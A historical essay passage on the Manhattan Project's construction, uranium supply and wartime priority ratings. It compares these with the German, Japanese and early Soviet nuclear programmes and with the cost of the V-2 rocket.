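At S-50, the substitute was scarce too. Thermal diffusion needed large amounts of steam, and the plant took it from the K-25 powerhouse, which could then generate less electricity. To make up the difference, TVA had to build another high-voltage line to K-25 for $257,000. That small sum paid only for a connection to existing generators. Without spare capacity elsewhere on the system, running S-50 would have left K-25 with less power.

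The Army was more successful at finding a substitute for scarce technical staff. Scientists had operated the calutrons at Berkeley, but the operators at Oak Ridge included many young women who had just finished high school, later nicknamed the "Calutron Girls". Y-12 employed some 22,000 people at its peak, so the Army could never have staffed it with physicists. Once engineers had made the physicists' work routine, the plant could hire from a much larger pool of workers, although it still needed thousands of them.

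### Building the site and the town

At Y-12, the contractor Stone & Webster could not produce blueprints fast enough for its builders, and work on the Beta plant started before it was formally authorised. Y-12 alone needed 38 million board feet of lumber, about 90,000 cubic metres. The Department of Energy puts its construction workforce at almost 12,000 at the peak in July 1944, but the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History gives more than 15,000 for 1943. Labourers were easier to recruit than workers skilled enough to meet the rigid specifications, and some jobs also required a special security clearance.

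The plants needed a town for their workers because few people lived nearby. The Manhattan District planned first for 13,000 residents, then 42,000, then 66,000, but the population reached about 75,000 in the summer of 1945, making Oak Ridge the fifth-largest city in Tennessee. The town still could not house its whole workforce, which had peaked at 82,000 in May. About 50 subsidised bus routes brought in workers from as far as 90 miles away, and at one time almost 25,000 vehicles a day carried others.

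The town's architects used materials that were not critical to the war and avoided using tradesmen whom the plants needed more. Houses followed the slope of the land to reduce grading, and most kitchens faced the street to shorten the pipes. Many houses arrived in sections with the plumbing and wiring already in place, and workers handed over 30 or 40 a day. Other residents lived in dormitories, trailers or basic one-room huts. The District assigned 750 small prefabricated units, known as Victory Cottages, to Black residents.

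To find enough builders, the District hired as many contractors as it could and let each use its own sources of labour. The workforce on the town and its services reached more than 15,000 in April 1944, at least as many as Y-12 had needed by the Department of Energy's count. No railway entered the site when the Army bought the land, so Stone & Webster laid a line to the town and Y-12. By the end of October 1944, more than 36,000 freight cars had arrived on it, and K-25 had a separate railway. The Army and its partners also built or improved about 300 miles of roads and streets within the reservation.

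The town, utilities and transport links cost about $107 million to build, more than the project had spent on Los Alamos by the end of 1945, and more than half of that went on housing. The town ran at a loss, partly because the District subsidised buses and dormitories to attract and keep workers. By the end of 1946, the company that managed most services had spent about $70.5 million and taken in $25.9 million, and the government paid the difference.

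## How the Manhattan Project obtained ore, materials and first claim on industry

By the end of 1946 the Manhattan Project had acquired about 10,000 short tons (9,100 tonnes) of uranium oxide, nearly six times its original target of 1,700 tons. Most of the oxide it used during the war came from ore that companies had mined for radium or vanadium. The project had few rivals for uranium, but every war programme wanted steel, copper, valves and skilled workers. The project relied on the government's power to decide whose orders came first to get those.

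### Uranium ore

| Source | Share of oxide to end of 1946 | Approximate amount | In place before the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian Congo | 68.3% | 6,830 tons | A large stock of very rich ore, some of it already in New York |
| Colorado Plateau | 13.2% | 1,320 tons | Vanadium mines and mills |
| Canada | 11.1% | 1,110 tons | A closed mine and a working refinery |
| Other sources, including material captured in Europe | 7.3% | 730 tons | Various stocks |

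Before the war, uranium had little commercial value. Mining companies wanted the radium that forms as uranium decays, and the uranium went mainly to makers of ceramics, who used about 150 tons of oxide a year as a colouring. The Belgian company Union Minière du Haut-Katanga owned the richest deposit, at Shinkolobwe in the Congo. The best ore there was at least 65% oxide, while 0.03% was considered good elsewhere, and the mine's waste heaps contained up to 20%. By 1937 the company had thirty years' supply in stock, so it closed the mine.

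In August 1940 the company's director, Edgar Sengier, ordered part of the ore stock shipped to New York because he feared that Germany would take over the colony. About 1,250 tons arrived by December and were stored in steel drums in a warehouse on Staten Island. When Sengier met American officials in March 1942, they asked only about his cobalt. The Army bought the ore that September, after Kenneth Nichols wrote out an eight-sentence agreement with Sengier on a legal pad. The agreement also gave the United States first rights to another 3,000 tons in the Congo.

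The two sides settled on $1.60 a pound, including 60 cents for refining. According to a Department of Energy summary of the contracts with Sengier's American subsidiary, finished black oxide was priced at $2.05 a pound, the same commercial price that potters paid in 1941.

New mining would have taken much longer. In the autumn of 1943 Groves tried to get Shinkolobwe reopened, but Sengier estimated that it would take 18 to 20 months to install equipment, pump out the flooded workings and assemble a workforce. The parties did not sign a contract until September 1944, so by his estimate the first new ore would come in the spring of 1946. Deliveries rose sharply then, from 850 tons of oxide between the Japanese surrender and the end of March to 1,969 tons in the next three months. The Congo ore in the wartime bombs therefore almost certainly came from stocks already above ground.

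If there had been no stock and the Army had started reopening the mine in September 1942, the first ore would have come out in the spring of 1944, by the same estimate. That ore would then have had to be refined and made into metal before it could fuel Hanford's first reactor, which started up in September 1944. The reactor would probably have been delayed by some months, although Canadian and American ore might have shortened the delay.

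Canada's own ore came from the Eldorado mine on Great Bear Lake, close to the Arctic Circle. Boats could reach the mine only from July to early October, and aircraft carried people, supplies and some of the ore the rest of the year. Its owner had closed the mine in 1940 with five years' stock in hand and reopened it in 1942.

Eldorado's refinery at Port Hope, Ontario, was probably more important than its mine at Great Bear Lake. According to *Canadian Contributions to the Manhattan Project and Early Nuclear Research* (2021), the refinery was one of the few plants in the world that could turn pitchblende, the main uranium ore, into oxide. It refined all of the first 1,200 tons of ore from the Congo and supplied most of the project's oxide for the first three years. Most of the uranium from Eldorado's own mine probably went into research reactors.

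On the Colorado Plateau, the project could draw on mines and mills that a wartime vanadium programme was already supporting. Vanadium is used to strengthen steel, and its ore there also contains uranium. According to the Utah Geological Survey, the Metals Reserve Company, a federal agency, set out to buy five million pounds of vanadium for the war stockpile. It raised the price it paid for ore, took over a mill at Monticello, Utah, and spent $95,000 turning an abandoned lead smelter at Durango, Colorado, into a vanadium plant.

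### From ore to usable material

Each production method needed uranium in a different form. Hanford's reactors used uranium metal, the calutrons at Y-12 used uranium tetrachloride, and K-25 used uranium hexafluoride gas. Making that gas required fluorine, which became one of the project's main purchases.

Mallinckrodt Chemical Works, an established firm in St Louis, was making a ton of purified uranium oxide a day by July 1942, before Groves took charge. According to a November 1944 security memorandum from the Manhattan Engineer District, the plant took in black oxide and converted it to a sodium salt, then to orange oxide, and finally to brown oxide. Mallinckrodt already knew how to make such chemicals, but turning the oxide into metal was harder and required new industrial knowledge. A group at Iowa State College worked out a practical process, which became available in 1943.

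By the end of 1946, refining and processing had cost $58.6 million, more than twice the $27.6 million spent on raw materials, partly because the ore was cheap.

The first three nuclear devices took about 56 tonnes of uranium, less than 1% of the uranium in the oxide the project had acquired by the end of 1946. The Hiroshima bomb contained about 60 kilograms of enriched uranium, which would have required at least 8.3 tonnes of natural uranium. The test device and the Nagasaki bomb each used about 6 kilograms of plutonium, made from some 24 tonnes of irradiated uranium.

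The comparison exaggerates the waste. A reactor needs a full load of fuel before it can run, and the enrichment plants could not extract every atom of uranium-235. Some of the oxide arrived after the war, and from 1944 the American and British governments also bought ore to keep it from other countries. Still, a builder who wanted only a few bombs would have needed far less ore than the Manhattan Project bought.

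The project's reactors also needed graphite pure enough not to absorb too many neutrons. Heavy water was the backup to graphite, and the four plants that made it were in Trail, British Columbia; Morgantown, West Virginia; Montgomery, Alabama; and Dana, Indiana, according to Wellerstein.

### How a priority rating worked

In June 1940 Congress allowed the President to put Army and Navy orders ahead of private ones. From January 1942 the War Production Board, under Donald Nelson, controlled the country's production. Projects put their priority ratings on their purchase orders, and manufacturers had to schedule the orders by rating. The highest rating, AAA, was meant for emergencies. Below it were AA-1, AA-2X and AA-3.

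A rating was only one of several controls on materials and production. Agencies that used steel, copper or aluminium also had to forecast their needs each quarter and obtain an allotment. Machine tools had their own ranking, with three-quarters of production going to the armed forces. The Board also "froze" some factory schedules so that urgent orders would not keep interrupting production. If other methods failed, it could send a manufacturer a directive, a written instruction to make a particular item before others or even to move workers to it. An account from the U.S. Naval Institute (1943) lists five such methods of control and stresses that none was complete without the others.

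In June 1942 President Roosevelt approved a report that recommended giving the highest priority to whichever plants looked most promising and would take the fewest critical materials from other urgent programmes. The project nevertheless started with a priority rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction that year. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had reserved the higher ratings, AA-1 and AA-2, for programmes such as landing craft, synthetic rubber, aircraft and high-octane aviation fuel, and had barred construction projects from using them. The Manhattan District saw one advantage in AA-3, which was ordinary enough not to draw attention to a secret project.

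| Date | What the project received |
|---|---|
| 23 July 1942 | AA-3 for the whole project |
| 26 September 1942 | Authority to give individual items AAA |
| 12 February 1943 | Authority to give individual items AA-1 or AA-2X |
| 22 March 1943 | AA-2X for the whole project |
| 1 July 1944 | AA-1 for the whole project |

### The AAA authority

Groves obtained the power to use the AAA rating just after taking over the project. Nelson wrote to him on 19 September 1942 that he was "in full accord" with delegating it, and the Army formally granted the authority a week later. The district engineer could then give an item AAA, or any sufficient lower rating except AA-1 and AA-2, if he believed he could not otherwise get it in time.

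The War Production Board normally wanted a detailed justification for each AAA rating. The project could not explain what it was building, so the Board let the District's liaison officer in Washington issue the ratings himself and report each one within 24 hours. The District's history calls this the only delegation of its kind.

According to Book Summaries, Groves said in his memoir that he had won Nelson over by threatening to recommend that the government abandon the project. The threat is plausible, but the account is Groves's own, and Nelson's letter shows no sign of a quarrel.

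James Conant, one of the Manhattan Project's senior scientific administrators, said in a 1965 interview that getting the AAA rating was one of the project's turning points, according to the Nuclear Museum. Yet the District used the rating sparingly, since most purchases needed less help or a different kind. From October 1942 to March 1946 it issued AAA certificates for a little over $77 million of goods, about 4% of what the project had spent by the end of 1945.

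AAA ratings covered only a small part of the project's spending, but from October 1944 to February 1945 the District accounted for $9 million, or 41%, of all AAA ratings in the country. The rest of the Army had 23%, and the Navy, merchant shipping and all other programmes shared 36%.

An order with General Electric in early 1943 shows why AA-3 was not enough. The project wanted about $5 million of equipment from five plants, where more than 80% of existing orders carried AA-1. Groves wrote that General Electric could not schedule delivery with an AA-3 rating. The District had to use AAA for much of the order, although AA-1 would have been enough and would have disrupted other customers less. Groves expected to place at least $20 million of similar orders in the next three or four months. The Army granted him permission to use AA-1 on individual items five days after he asked.

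The War Production Board later raised the project's overall rating to AA-2X and then AA-1, when it did the same for other construction projects. As more customers obtained high ratings, each rating gave less of an advantage, and the District needed the increases partly to maintain its relative priority.

### When a high rating was not enough

A priority rating could move an order to the front of the queue, but it could not make a factory produce faster. The engineering firm Allis-Chalmers ran a government-owned plant near Milwaukee that made the blowers for pumping uranium gas through K-25. Production was already lagging in July 1943. In the spring of 1944 the project obtained AAA ratings and a frozen schedule for the blowers, but by July it was clear that the plant would miss the schedule. The plant needed more machinists, so in August the War Production Board ordered Allis-Chalmers to move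 about 300 from its main works. The board also set a new schedule, running until March 1945, for the remaining 4,880 blowers.

Top-priority orders could also conflict when there were too many of them. Thordarson Electric, a Chicago transformer maker, had more than 100 of the project's orders marked AAA at once. Army officers and contractors each told the company that their job was the most important in the war. The District eventually took over the scheduling of almost the entire plant for about a year.

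In the summer of 1944, the Manhattan Project reserved about 95% of the alloy-steel machining capacity at the Duriron Company, a valve maker in Dayton, Ohio. Duriron's other customers included producers of high-octane fuel, chemicals for heavy ammunition, and rayon cord for tyres. At about the same time, the project's orders for bellows tied up the whole bellows industry, including its supplier in Knoxville.

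The District says that it benefited from more directives than any other programme in the war. It received several thousand directives to change production schedules, and about 1,200 special orders to steel mills and foundries. Groves's staff also found workers for suppliers, obtained draft deferments, bought production equipment and looked for new firms that could take on some of the work. The extra capacity sometimes helped other war programmes.

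When new equipment was unavailable, the project looked for used equipment. In early 1944 Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools almost at once, but manufacturers were quoting four to six months for delivery. The Navy was cancelling aircraft contracts at the Brewster plant on Long Island, which had hundreds of tools. The District posted an officer there to stop other agencies from removing the tools it wanted, while Army trucks stood by to take them west, and it got all 70. Over the whole project it acquired about 4,000 used tools and 5,000 new ones.

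Nearly all the construction equipment also came from Army projects or other government work. At one time the project was using more than 12,000 pieces of it. To fill one laboratory order for 80,000 pounds of stainless steel, buyers went from warehouse to warehouse, collecting two, three or four pieces at a time. With Soviet agreement, the project also took an essential machine that was about to go to the Soviet Union, and replaced it before the Soviets had arranged to ship it.

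These are the District's own examples, so they naturally show its staff at their most resourceful. They also show how much manufacturing the United States already had. Even the improvisations depended on the output of other factories, contracts that other programmes had finished with, and officials who could allocate both.

### Land, money and contractors

Groves could also use the government's legal power to take land, so the owners at Hanford could dispute only the price. The Canadian government used its power to take property too. It began secretly buying shares in Eldorado in 1942, and in January 1944 it announced that it was taking over the company. The remaining shareholders received C$1.35 a share, less than many had paid.

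The project's spending received very little scrutiny. In a Federation of American Scientists article, Wellerstein explains that Roosevelt paid for the early work from discretionary funds he already controlled. Vannevar Bush had warned him that defending the request before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy. Officials turned away members of Congress who tried to investigate, and later told a few members about the project so that they could approve further spending. Bank auditors had instructions not to question the account that received payments for Sengier's ore.

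Most contractors already had organisations suited to the work. Stone & Webster, the engineering firm that built Y-12, also bought uranium at first, but when the job grew, the Army took over procurement so that the company could concentrate on the plant. The Army could hire a large part of the supply chain through one corporate group, Union Carbide. One of its subsidiaries operated K-25, and its other companies included the vanadium producer at Uravan, Colorado; the graphite maker National Carbon; and Linde Air Products, which refined uranium near Buffalo.

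Existing companies could not always do the new work quickly. Neither K-25's barrier nor a factory for separating plutonium had a commercial predecessor. But the District could build these while buying lumber, motors, trucks, pipe and electrical gear from industries that already made them. More than 55,000 carloads of materials and equipment went to Tennessee alone.

### Competition for workers and materials

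Workers were harder to allocate than steel because the government could not order factories to supply electricians. In July 1943 Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, asked the head of the War Manpower Commission to give the needs of the project's two main construction jobs priority over every other activity. Admiral Ernest King, who commanded the Navy, agreed.

By May 1945, only the Manhattan Project and certain aircraft carriers were in the top class of the government's ranking of factories' labour needs. If the two competed for workers, the Manhattan Project came first. The ranking helped suppliers as well as the building sites, since an Army representative could request it for a particular factory. But it did not end the shortages of skilled labour at Hanford and Oak Ridge.

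The most direct evidence that rival programmes slowed the project is a letter from Patterson to Nelson in January 1944. Patterson wrote that publicity for landing craft and high-octane fuel had "begun to affect the progress" of the work, and that the effect would become serious unless corrected. He gave no figure for the time lost, and he had a reason to emphasise the danger because he was asking for a statement that the project came before all other programmes.

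In the same letter, Patterson claimed that the project's needs had not been large enough, or of the right kind, to interfere seriously with other important work. The District's later history records more disruption. Research, construction and production overlapped, so designs changed late and contractors placed countless last-minute orders. Nearly all of these needed AAA ratings, directives or other special treatment. The orders disrupted factories and delayed other important programmes, and officials at the War Production Board and in the Army's supply command complained repeatedly.

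The project's total purchases were small compared with American war production, but an order for a few hundred valves or transformers could occupy a specialised factory that several programmes needed. The project also competed for copper, which was in short supply. The District could have insisted on copper for Y-12's magnets, but it feared this would seriously interfere with the production of artillery shells, so it borrowed silver from the Treasury instead.

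The United States could give the atomic project top priority and still build landing craft, bombers and synthetic-rubber plants on a huge scale. Japan had much less industrial capacity to spare. According to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project* (2010), Japanese scientists built several cyclotrons, machines that accelerate atomic particles, but their bomb research could not keep a high priority as shortages worsened.

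## Germany and Japan in the Second World War: small nuclear programmes and one large rocket programme

Germany began military research on nuclear fission in September 1939, almost three years before the Manhattan Project formally started. The Japanese army followed in April 1941. Neither country built an enrichment plant or a reactor that could produce plutonium in quantity. Germany did fund one very large weapons project, the V-2 rocket, which cost about 200 times as much as its nuclear research.

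### Germany's uranium project

Soon after the war began, the German Army's weapons office, Army Ordnance, took over the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics in Berlin and made it the centre of a nuclear programme spread over several cities. Kurt Diebner, an Army physicist, managed the institute. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theoretical physicist still in Germany, advised it and became its director in 1942.

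German scientists recognised two routes to a bomb early. According to Mark Walker's *Eine Waffenschmiede?* (2005), Heisenberg worked out in the winter of 1939–40 that a reactor would run on uranium combined with either heavy water or very pure graphite. He added that nearly pure uranium-235 would be a far stronger explosive than any other. In July 1940 his colleague Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker reported that a reactor would produce a new element that should also be explosive.

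The German nuclear programme remained small. Popp, de Klerk and Reed (2026), in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?*, cite an estimate that it cost 10 million marks over the whole war. At the 1940 exchange rate of 2.5 marks to the dollar, that is $4 million, or 0.2% of the cost of the Manhattan Project. According to Walker, the Berlin institute had 55 staff in March 1944, 18 of them physicists. That count excludes Diebner's team and the groups at other institutes, but Los Alamos alone had more than 2,500 people by the end of the war.

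Materials limited the work more than staff did. The physicist Walther Bothe found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. According to Walker, another physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, showed that impurities in the samples were to blame, and Army Ordnance accepted that very pure graphite would probably work but thought the purification would cost too much. Later writers often called Bothe's result the mistake that ruined the German project, but Popp and colleagues cite recent research that found his measurement correct for the graphite he had, which was less pure than the American kind. In both Walker's and Popp's accounts, the choice of heavy water depended on what German industry could supply at an acceptable price.

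Heavy water looked cheap to Germany because the only large producer, Norsk Hydro, was in occupied Norway. In November 1941 Heisenberg estimated that a first reactor would need 5 to 10 tonnes each of heavy water and uranium metal. Norsk Hydro's output rose from 10 kilograms a month to an eventual 180, and even at the higher rate 5 tonnes would have taken nearly 28 months. The company also put its nitrogen business first, and Allied sabotage and bombing interrupted production.

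| Material | German programme | Manhattan Project |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water | About 1.4 tonnes in Heisenberg's last experiment, spring 1945 | About 30 tonnes produced by the end of 1945, as a backup to graphite |
| Uranium metal | About 13.7 tonnes produced in the whole war | About 100 tonnes in the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge |

Even the reactor Heisenberg wanted would have been far too small to supply a bomb. The first American heavy-water reactor used about 6.3 tonnes of heavy water and ran at 300 kilowatts. Popp and colleagues estimate plutonium production at about 0.75 grams a day per megawatt. At that rate, a 300-kilowatt reactor would have taken 73 years to make the 6 kilograms in one bomb. Better cooling could have raised the power, but making that much plutonium in 80 days would have required 100 megawatts, more than 300 times as much power.

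### The decision of 1942

In early December 1941, after the German advance in the Soviet Union had stalled, Army Ordnance called in the heads of the institutes. Walker writes that Army Ordnance asked them for the first time when the new weapons would be ready and whether they could affect the outcome of the war. In February 1942, Diebner and others estimated in a long report that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of explosive material. They stressed that the supply of uranium metal and heavy water now limited how fast the work could proceed. The Army concluded that neither side would win the war with nuclear weapons, and it handed the project to the civilian Reich Research Council.

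On 4 June 1942 Heisenberg told Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and other officials that a small experiment in Leipzig, with 150 litres of heavy water and 600 kilograms of uranium metal, had multiplied neutrons. He said that a version three to six times as wide would be a working reactor. Volume grows with the cube of the width, so a version with the same proportions would have needed 27 to 216 times as much material. Even the lower figure would have meant about 16 tonnes of uranium metal, more than Germany produced during the entire war.

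Heisenberg also said that a reactor might one day lead to explosives a million times more powerful than existing ones. He warned that nuclear energy could suddenly become decisive if the war with America lasted several more years. Speer continued to support the research, but at laboratory scale.

For the rest of the war, two teams competed for the same scarce materials. Heisenberg's group wanted large uranium plates, which the manufacturer found difficult to cast. Diebner's group made do with small cubes and got better results. Heisenberg's colleagues eventually copied the cube design because they had no time during the war to make anything else. Bombing forced the Berlin institute to move to southern Germany, where its last experiment came close to a self-sustaining chain reaction.

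Diebner's group may have built and tested a nuclear device in the last months of the war, according to evidence presented in *New light on Hitler's bomb* (Karlsch and Walker, 2005). Walker describes the device as shaped explosives around small samples of nuclear material. He does not compare it with the Hiroshima bomb and says it is unclear whether it produced any nuclear reactions. Popp and colleagues consider a bomb of this type impossible.

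### Japan's Army and Navy projects

Japan had two rival projects, both much smaller than Germany's. For the Army, Yoshio Nishina tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion at the RIKEN institute in Tokyo. For the Navy, Bunsaku Arakatsu of Kyoto Imperial University worked on centrifuges, starting with less than $80,000, according to the Nuclear Museum. The Japan Times (2003) reports scholars' estimates of $500,000 for the Army project and $150,000 for the Navy's. The combined total equals about six hours of Manhattan Project spending in 1944.

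Even small quantities of material were hard to get. Ryohei Nakane, who worked on the Army project, recalled that military leaders once considered scrapping a battleship to provide steel for the project. In April 1945 an American air raid destroyed Nishina's laboratory, and in June he declared the project over.

Another veteran of the project, Tatsusaburo Suzuki, said years later that it had made about 5 kilograms of impure uranium-235. If so, the uranium was probably barely enriched. The American thermal diffusion plant, S-50, cost some thirty times as much as the entire Army project, yet raised the share of uranium-235 only from 0.7% to 0.86%. Hopkins, a former associate director for nuclear weapons at Los Alamos, told the Los Angeles Times (1997) that it was "nonsense" to suggest that Japan had been close to a bomb. The American writer Robert Wilcox has claimed that Japan tested a nuclear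 device on 12 August 1945 at Hungnam, in what is now North Korea. History News Network reports that the historian Walter Grunden questions this.

A Navy committee under Captain Yoji Ito had already studied whether a bomb was worth attempting. It met between July 1942 and March 1943 and concluded that Japan would need ten years. In a widely repeated version of its findings, the work would also have taken a tenth of Japan's electric power and half its copper. An unsigned article on the website Weapons and Warfare attributes both figures to the committee. The article cites a page in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb at the end of its account, but no wartime document.

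Much of what English-speaking readers know about the Japanese work is secondhand. *Wartime Fission Research in Japan* (1980) names two main accounts, an essay by the historian John Dower and a book by a team of Japanese journalists that appeared in English in 1972. The figures for copper and electricity are best treated as a later report of what the committee believed, until someone produces its own papers.

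The electricity figure is at least plausible. At its peak, Oak Ridge used electricity at a rate of 2.4 billion kilowatt-hours a year. A country generating 24 billion kilowatt-hours a year, about an eleventh of US output, would have needed a tenth of its electricity to match that. The copper estimate is harder to judge because the Manhattan Project borrowed silver to meet what would have been its largest need for copper.

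The committee also concluded that neither Germany nor the United States could finish a bomb during the war. It was right about Germany but wrong about the United States, where such plants used less than 1% of the country's electricity. The Army continued its work despite the Navy's pessimism, and the two services joined forces only near the end of the war.

### Why Germany built no bomb

*Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) compares the scientists' performance, motives and institutional support in the two countries. Historians have argued mostly about Germany, whose failure is harder to explain because it had more of the necessary science and industry than Japan.

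The evidence for scientific error comes largely from Farm Hall, the English country house where British intelligence secretly recorded ten captured German scientists in 1945. Popp and colleagues find in the transcripts an "almost unbelievable, yet undeniable, ignorance" about nuclear weapons. Heisenberg had never tried to calculate a critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. He also believed, wrongly, that a reactor would regulate its own temperature, so a successful experiment might have exposed his colleagues to dangerous radiation.

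Britain had a bomb theory by March 1940, when the refugee physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls explained in a short memorandum how fast neutrons could make nearly pure uranium-235 explode. Popp and colleagues argue that Germany never had an equivalent theory, which left officials with no basis for committing large resources. In their view, Germany never started a bomb programme, rather than starting one and failing.

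The report of February 1942 provides some evidence on the other side, because it estimated that a bomb would need 10 to 100 kilograms of nuclear explosive. That range included the amount in the Hiroshima bomb, so it was good enough for an initial decision. But Popp and colleagues found no work on the physics of an explosive in the technical part of the report, and the range may have been little more than a guess.

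Germany could have corrected its physics quickly, but it would still have had no plant to make the fissile material. Frisch and Peierls apparently wrote their memorandum in a few days, and Heisenberg's group included people capable of the same work. American scientists had been confused too. In May 1941 an official committee was still describing a bomb that used slow neutrons, but it took up the idea of fast neutrons two months later.

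This is why Wellerstein thinks Heisenberg's understanding of chain reactions matters much less than the fact that Germany never came close to an industrial production programme. He accepts that the Germans were wrong about some things and behind on others, but not that their science was far off. Popp and colleagues better explain why nobody in Germany asked for factories in 1940. But their analysis of what would have followed supports Wellerstein, because they give a German plutonium programme only a slight chance of success even if its theory had been sound.

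They reach this conclusion by asking what the best possible German effort could have achieved. It would have needed to start by the middle of 1940, soon after American physicists published the work that pointed to plutonium, and to deliver several bombs by the middle of 1944, before the Allies landed in France. That allows four years, whereas the British and Americans took more than five from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the first test, with a larger economy and no bombs falling on their factories. German engineers would probably also have had to put the reactors and chemical plants underground.

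Lack of resources is a weaker explanation if it means only that Germany was too poor. Popp and colleagues cite a British estimate that Germany generated about 85 billion kilowatt-hours in 1943. A plant complex using as much electricity as Oak Ridge did in August 1945 would have taken 2.8% of that, which is more than three times the American share but not impossible. Specific shortages had more effect. Germany lacked heavy water and uranium metal, and it had no large cyclotron until shortly before the war ended, so its chemists could not make enough plutonium to study. But Japan had five cyclotrons and got no closer to a bomb, so Germany's lack of a large one can't have been decisive.

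Allied bombing and sabotage delayed German reactor experiments and centrifuge work, and reduced the supply of Norwegian heavy water. But most of the damage came after the Army had decided, in early 1942, that the bomb would not affect the war. Bombing therefore better explains Germany's lack of a working reactor in 1945 than its lack of a bomb programme.

Some writers have suggested that Heisenberg deliberately held the project back. In April 1941 Rudolf Ladenburg, a German refugee physicist in the United States, passed on a message that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work because he feared what would happen if it succeeded. Walker considers the records of Heisenberg's wartime activities complete enough to rule out deliberate delay, although he thinks Heisenberg did not push for nuclear weapons as hard as he could have. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply with Walker's later claim that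 the scientists did as much as they could with the materials they had.

The Army's judgement that no bomb could arrive in time fits the dates best. The Army reached it before most of the bombing, even though its own report said that a bomb could probably be made. The judgement was also correct for Germany. The Manhattan Project took about three years from its formal start to its first bombs. A German project that began in February 1942 and went equally fast would have finished in early 1945, when Allied armies were already on German soil. The Army's only mistake was to assume that the United States would reach the same conclusion and act on it.

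### What the V-2 cost and achieved

The V-2 rocket climbed to about 100 kilometres before falling on its target. According to Popp and colleagues, who rely on Speer's memoirs, Speer committed to it only after giving up on an atomic bomb in June 1942. The Army had been developing rockets since the 1930s, so that date can only mark the start of plans for large-scale production.

| Programme | Cost | In dollars | People |
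|---|---|---|---|
| German uranium project | 10 million marks | $4 million | 55 at the main institute, March 1944 |
| Japanese projects | – | $0.65 million | No reliable total |
| V-2 | 2 billion marks | $800 million | About 60,000 prisoners and forced labourers |
| Manhattan Project | – | $1,890 million | 125,000 at the peak |

The V-2 cost 2 billion marks. Spread over three years from the middle of 1942, that averages an estimated 0.6% of Germany's 1940 output a year, compared with 0.23% for the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1945. The estimate starts from American GDP in 1940, which was about $103 billion in the FRED series. German output that year was 44% of American output on the figures that Popp and colleagues use, or about $45 billion (113 billion marks at the official exchange rate). The rocket's full cost would be 1.8% of that one year's output.

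The 0.6% is very approximate. Nazi Germany controlled its currency tightly, and the official rate may have overstated what a mark could buy. At 3.5 marks to the dollar, German output in marks would be larger and the share would fall to 0.4%. If the 2 billion marks also include earlier development and cover five years, the share falls to about 0.25%. Fully counting prisoners' labour would raise the share, because they received no wages and the price in marks understates the labour involved. German output also changed during the war, which the 1940 figures do not reflect.

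Popp and colleagues infer that 2 billion marks burdened Germany about as much as $2 billion burdened the United States. This holds for the economies of 1940, but by 1944 American GDP had more than doubled, so the V-2 was probably the heavier burden unless Germany's output had grown as fast.

Given what it spent on the V-2, Germany could probably have afforded a project of this size. At American costs, the plutonium route alone would have come to roughly $701 million, or 1.75 billion marks, slightly less than Germany spent on the rocket. Copying the whole Manhattan Project would have cost 4.7 billion marks, more than twice as much as the V-2. Popp and colleagues agree that Germany possibly had the money and manpower for a few plutonium bombs, but they regard time as the scarcest resource.

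Germany could not simply have moved the rocket's resources to a bomb, however. Engineers developed the V-2 by improving a known technology step by step, and its problems often had simple solutions. When the rockets kept exploding as they re-entered the atmosphere, engineers packed glass wool around the explosive, after which 70% reached the ground before exploding. A plutonium bomb required reactors, remote-controlled chemistry and implosion, all of which were new. The 60,000 people who built the rockets were concentration camp prisoners and other forced labourers, and about 20,000 of them died from the conditions. They outnumbered the peak construction workforce at Hanford, but forced labour could not have replaced the trained engineers and operators whom DuPont brought to the site.

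This labour produced more than 600 rockets a month. Germany began firing them at Allied cities in September 1944, three months after the landings in Normandy, and surrendered the following May. The Allies could not shoot down a V-2 in flight, but the rocket was too inaccurate to hit a particular factory or headquarters, and it carried only about a tonne of ordinary explosive. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes. At 600 rockets a month, Germany would have needed just over two years to build enough V-2s to match that explosive energy, even if every rocket had worked.

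## The Soviet Union, Britain and China: repeating the bomb with a weaker economy

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, Britain in October 1952 and China in October 1964. All three committed most of their resources after the United States had shown that the bomb worked. They also had help with the science from spies, wartime colleagues or an ally. Even so, each took longer than the Manhattan Project's three years.

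### What Soviet spies supplied

Soviet physicists were not far behind the West when Germany invaded in June 1941. Shortly before the invasion, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton calculated that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of fissile uranium, the historian David Holloway says in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). That October a spy in London sent Moscow the findings of Britain's MAUD committee, which had judged a bomb feasible. Nobody acted on them for almost a year. German armies were approaching Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap.

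Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. Holloway estimates that it had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945, and in May its leaders asked for only 400 more at the main laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin made the bomb the state's highest priority. He later told Igor Kurchatov, the physicist in charge, to spare no expense. Moscow had a sound argument for the bomb nearly four years before Hiroshima, but it paid for factories only after the attack.

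The most valuable intelligence came from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos. He reported that plutonium gives off stray neutrons, which had forced the Americans to develop implosion. Soviet scientists could not have measured this themselves because they had no plutonium. Fuchs also described the bomb in detail, and Kurchatov and Khariton, under pressure to finish quickly, copied the American design. Holloway thinks Soviet physicists could have built a bomb without the spies, but more slowly.

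Other information was public. In August 1945 the American government published the Smyth Report, an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. It described how the project had made fissile material but not how implosion worked. In *What Has Their Bomb Cost the Chinese?*, Barnett (1966) used the report and other open sources to list what any bomb programme would need. Most of the items on such a list were mines, plants and trained people.

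### Finding uranium

In August 1945, the Soviet Union did not know where it would get its uranium. According to Medvedev's *Stalin and the Atomic Gulag*, Kurchatov wanted 200 tonnes of uranium metal, 50 for an experimental reactor and 150 for the first production reactor. He had started with 700 grams of powder. The known deposits in Central Asia were so poor that a tonne of concentrate required about 2,000 tonnes of ore. Donkeys carried it along mountain paths, at most 100 kilograms at a time.

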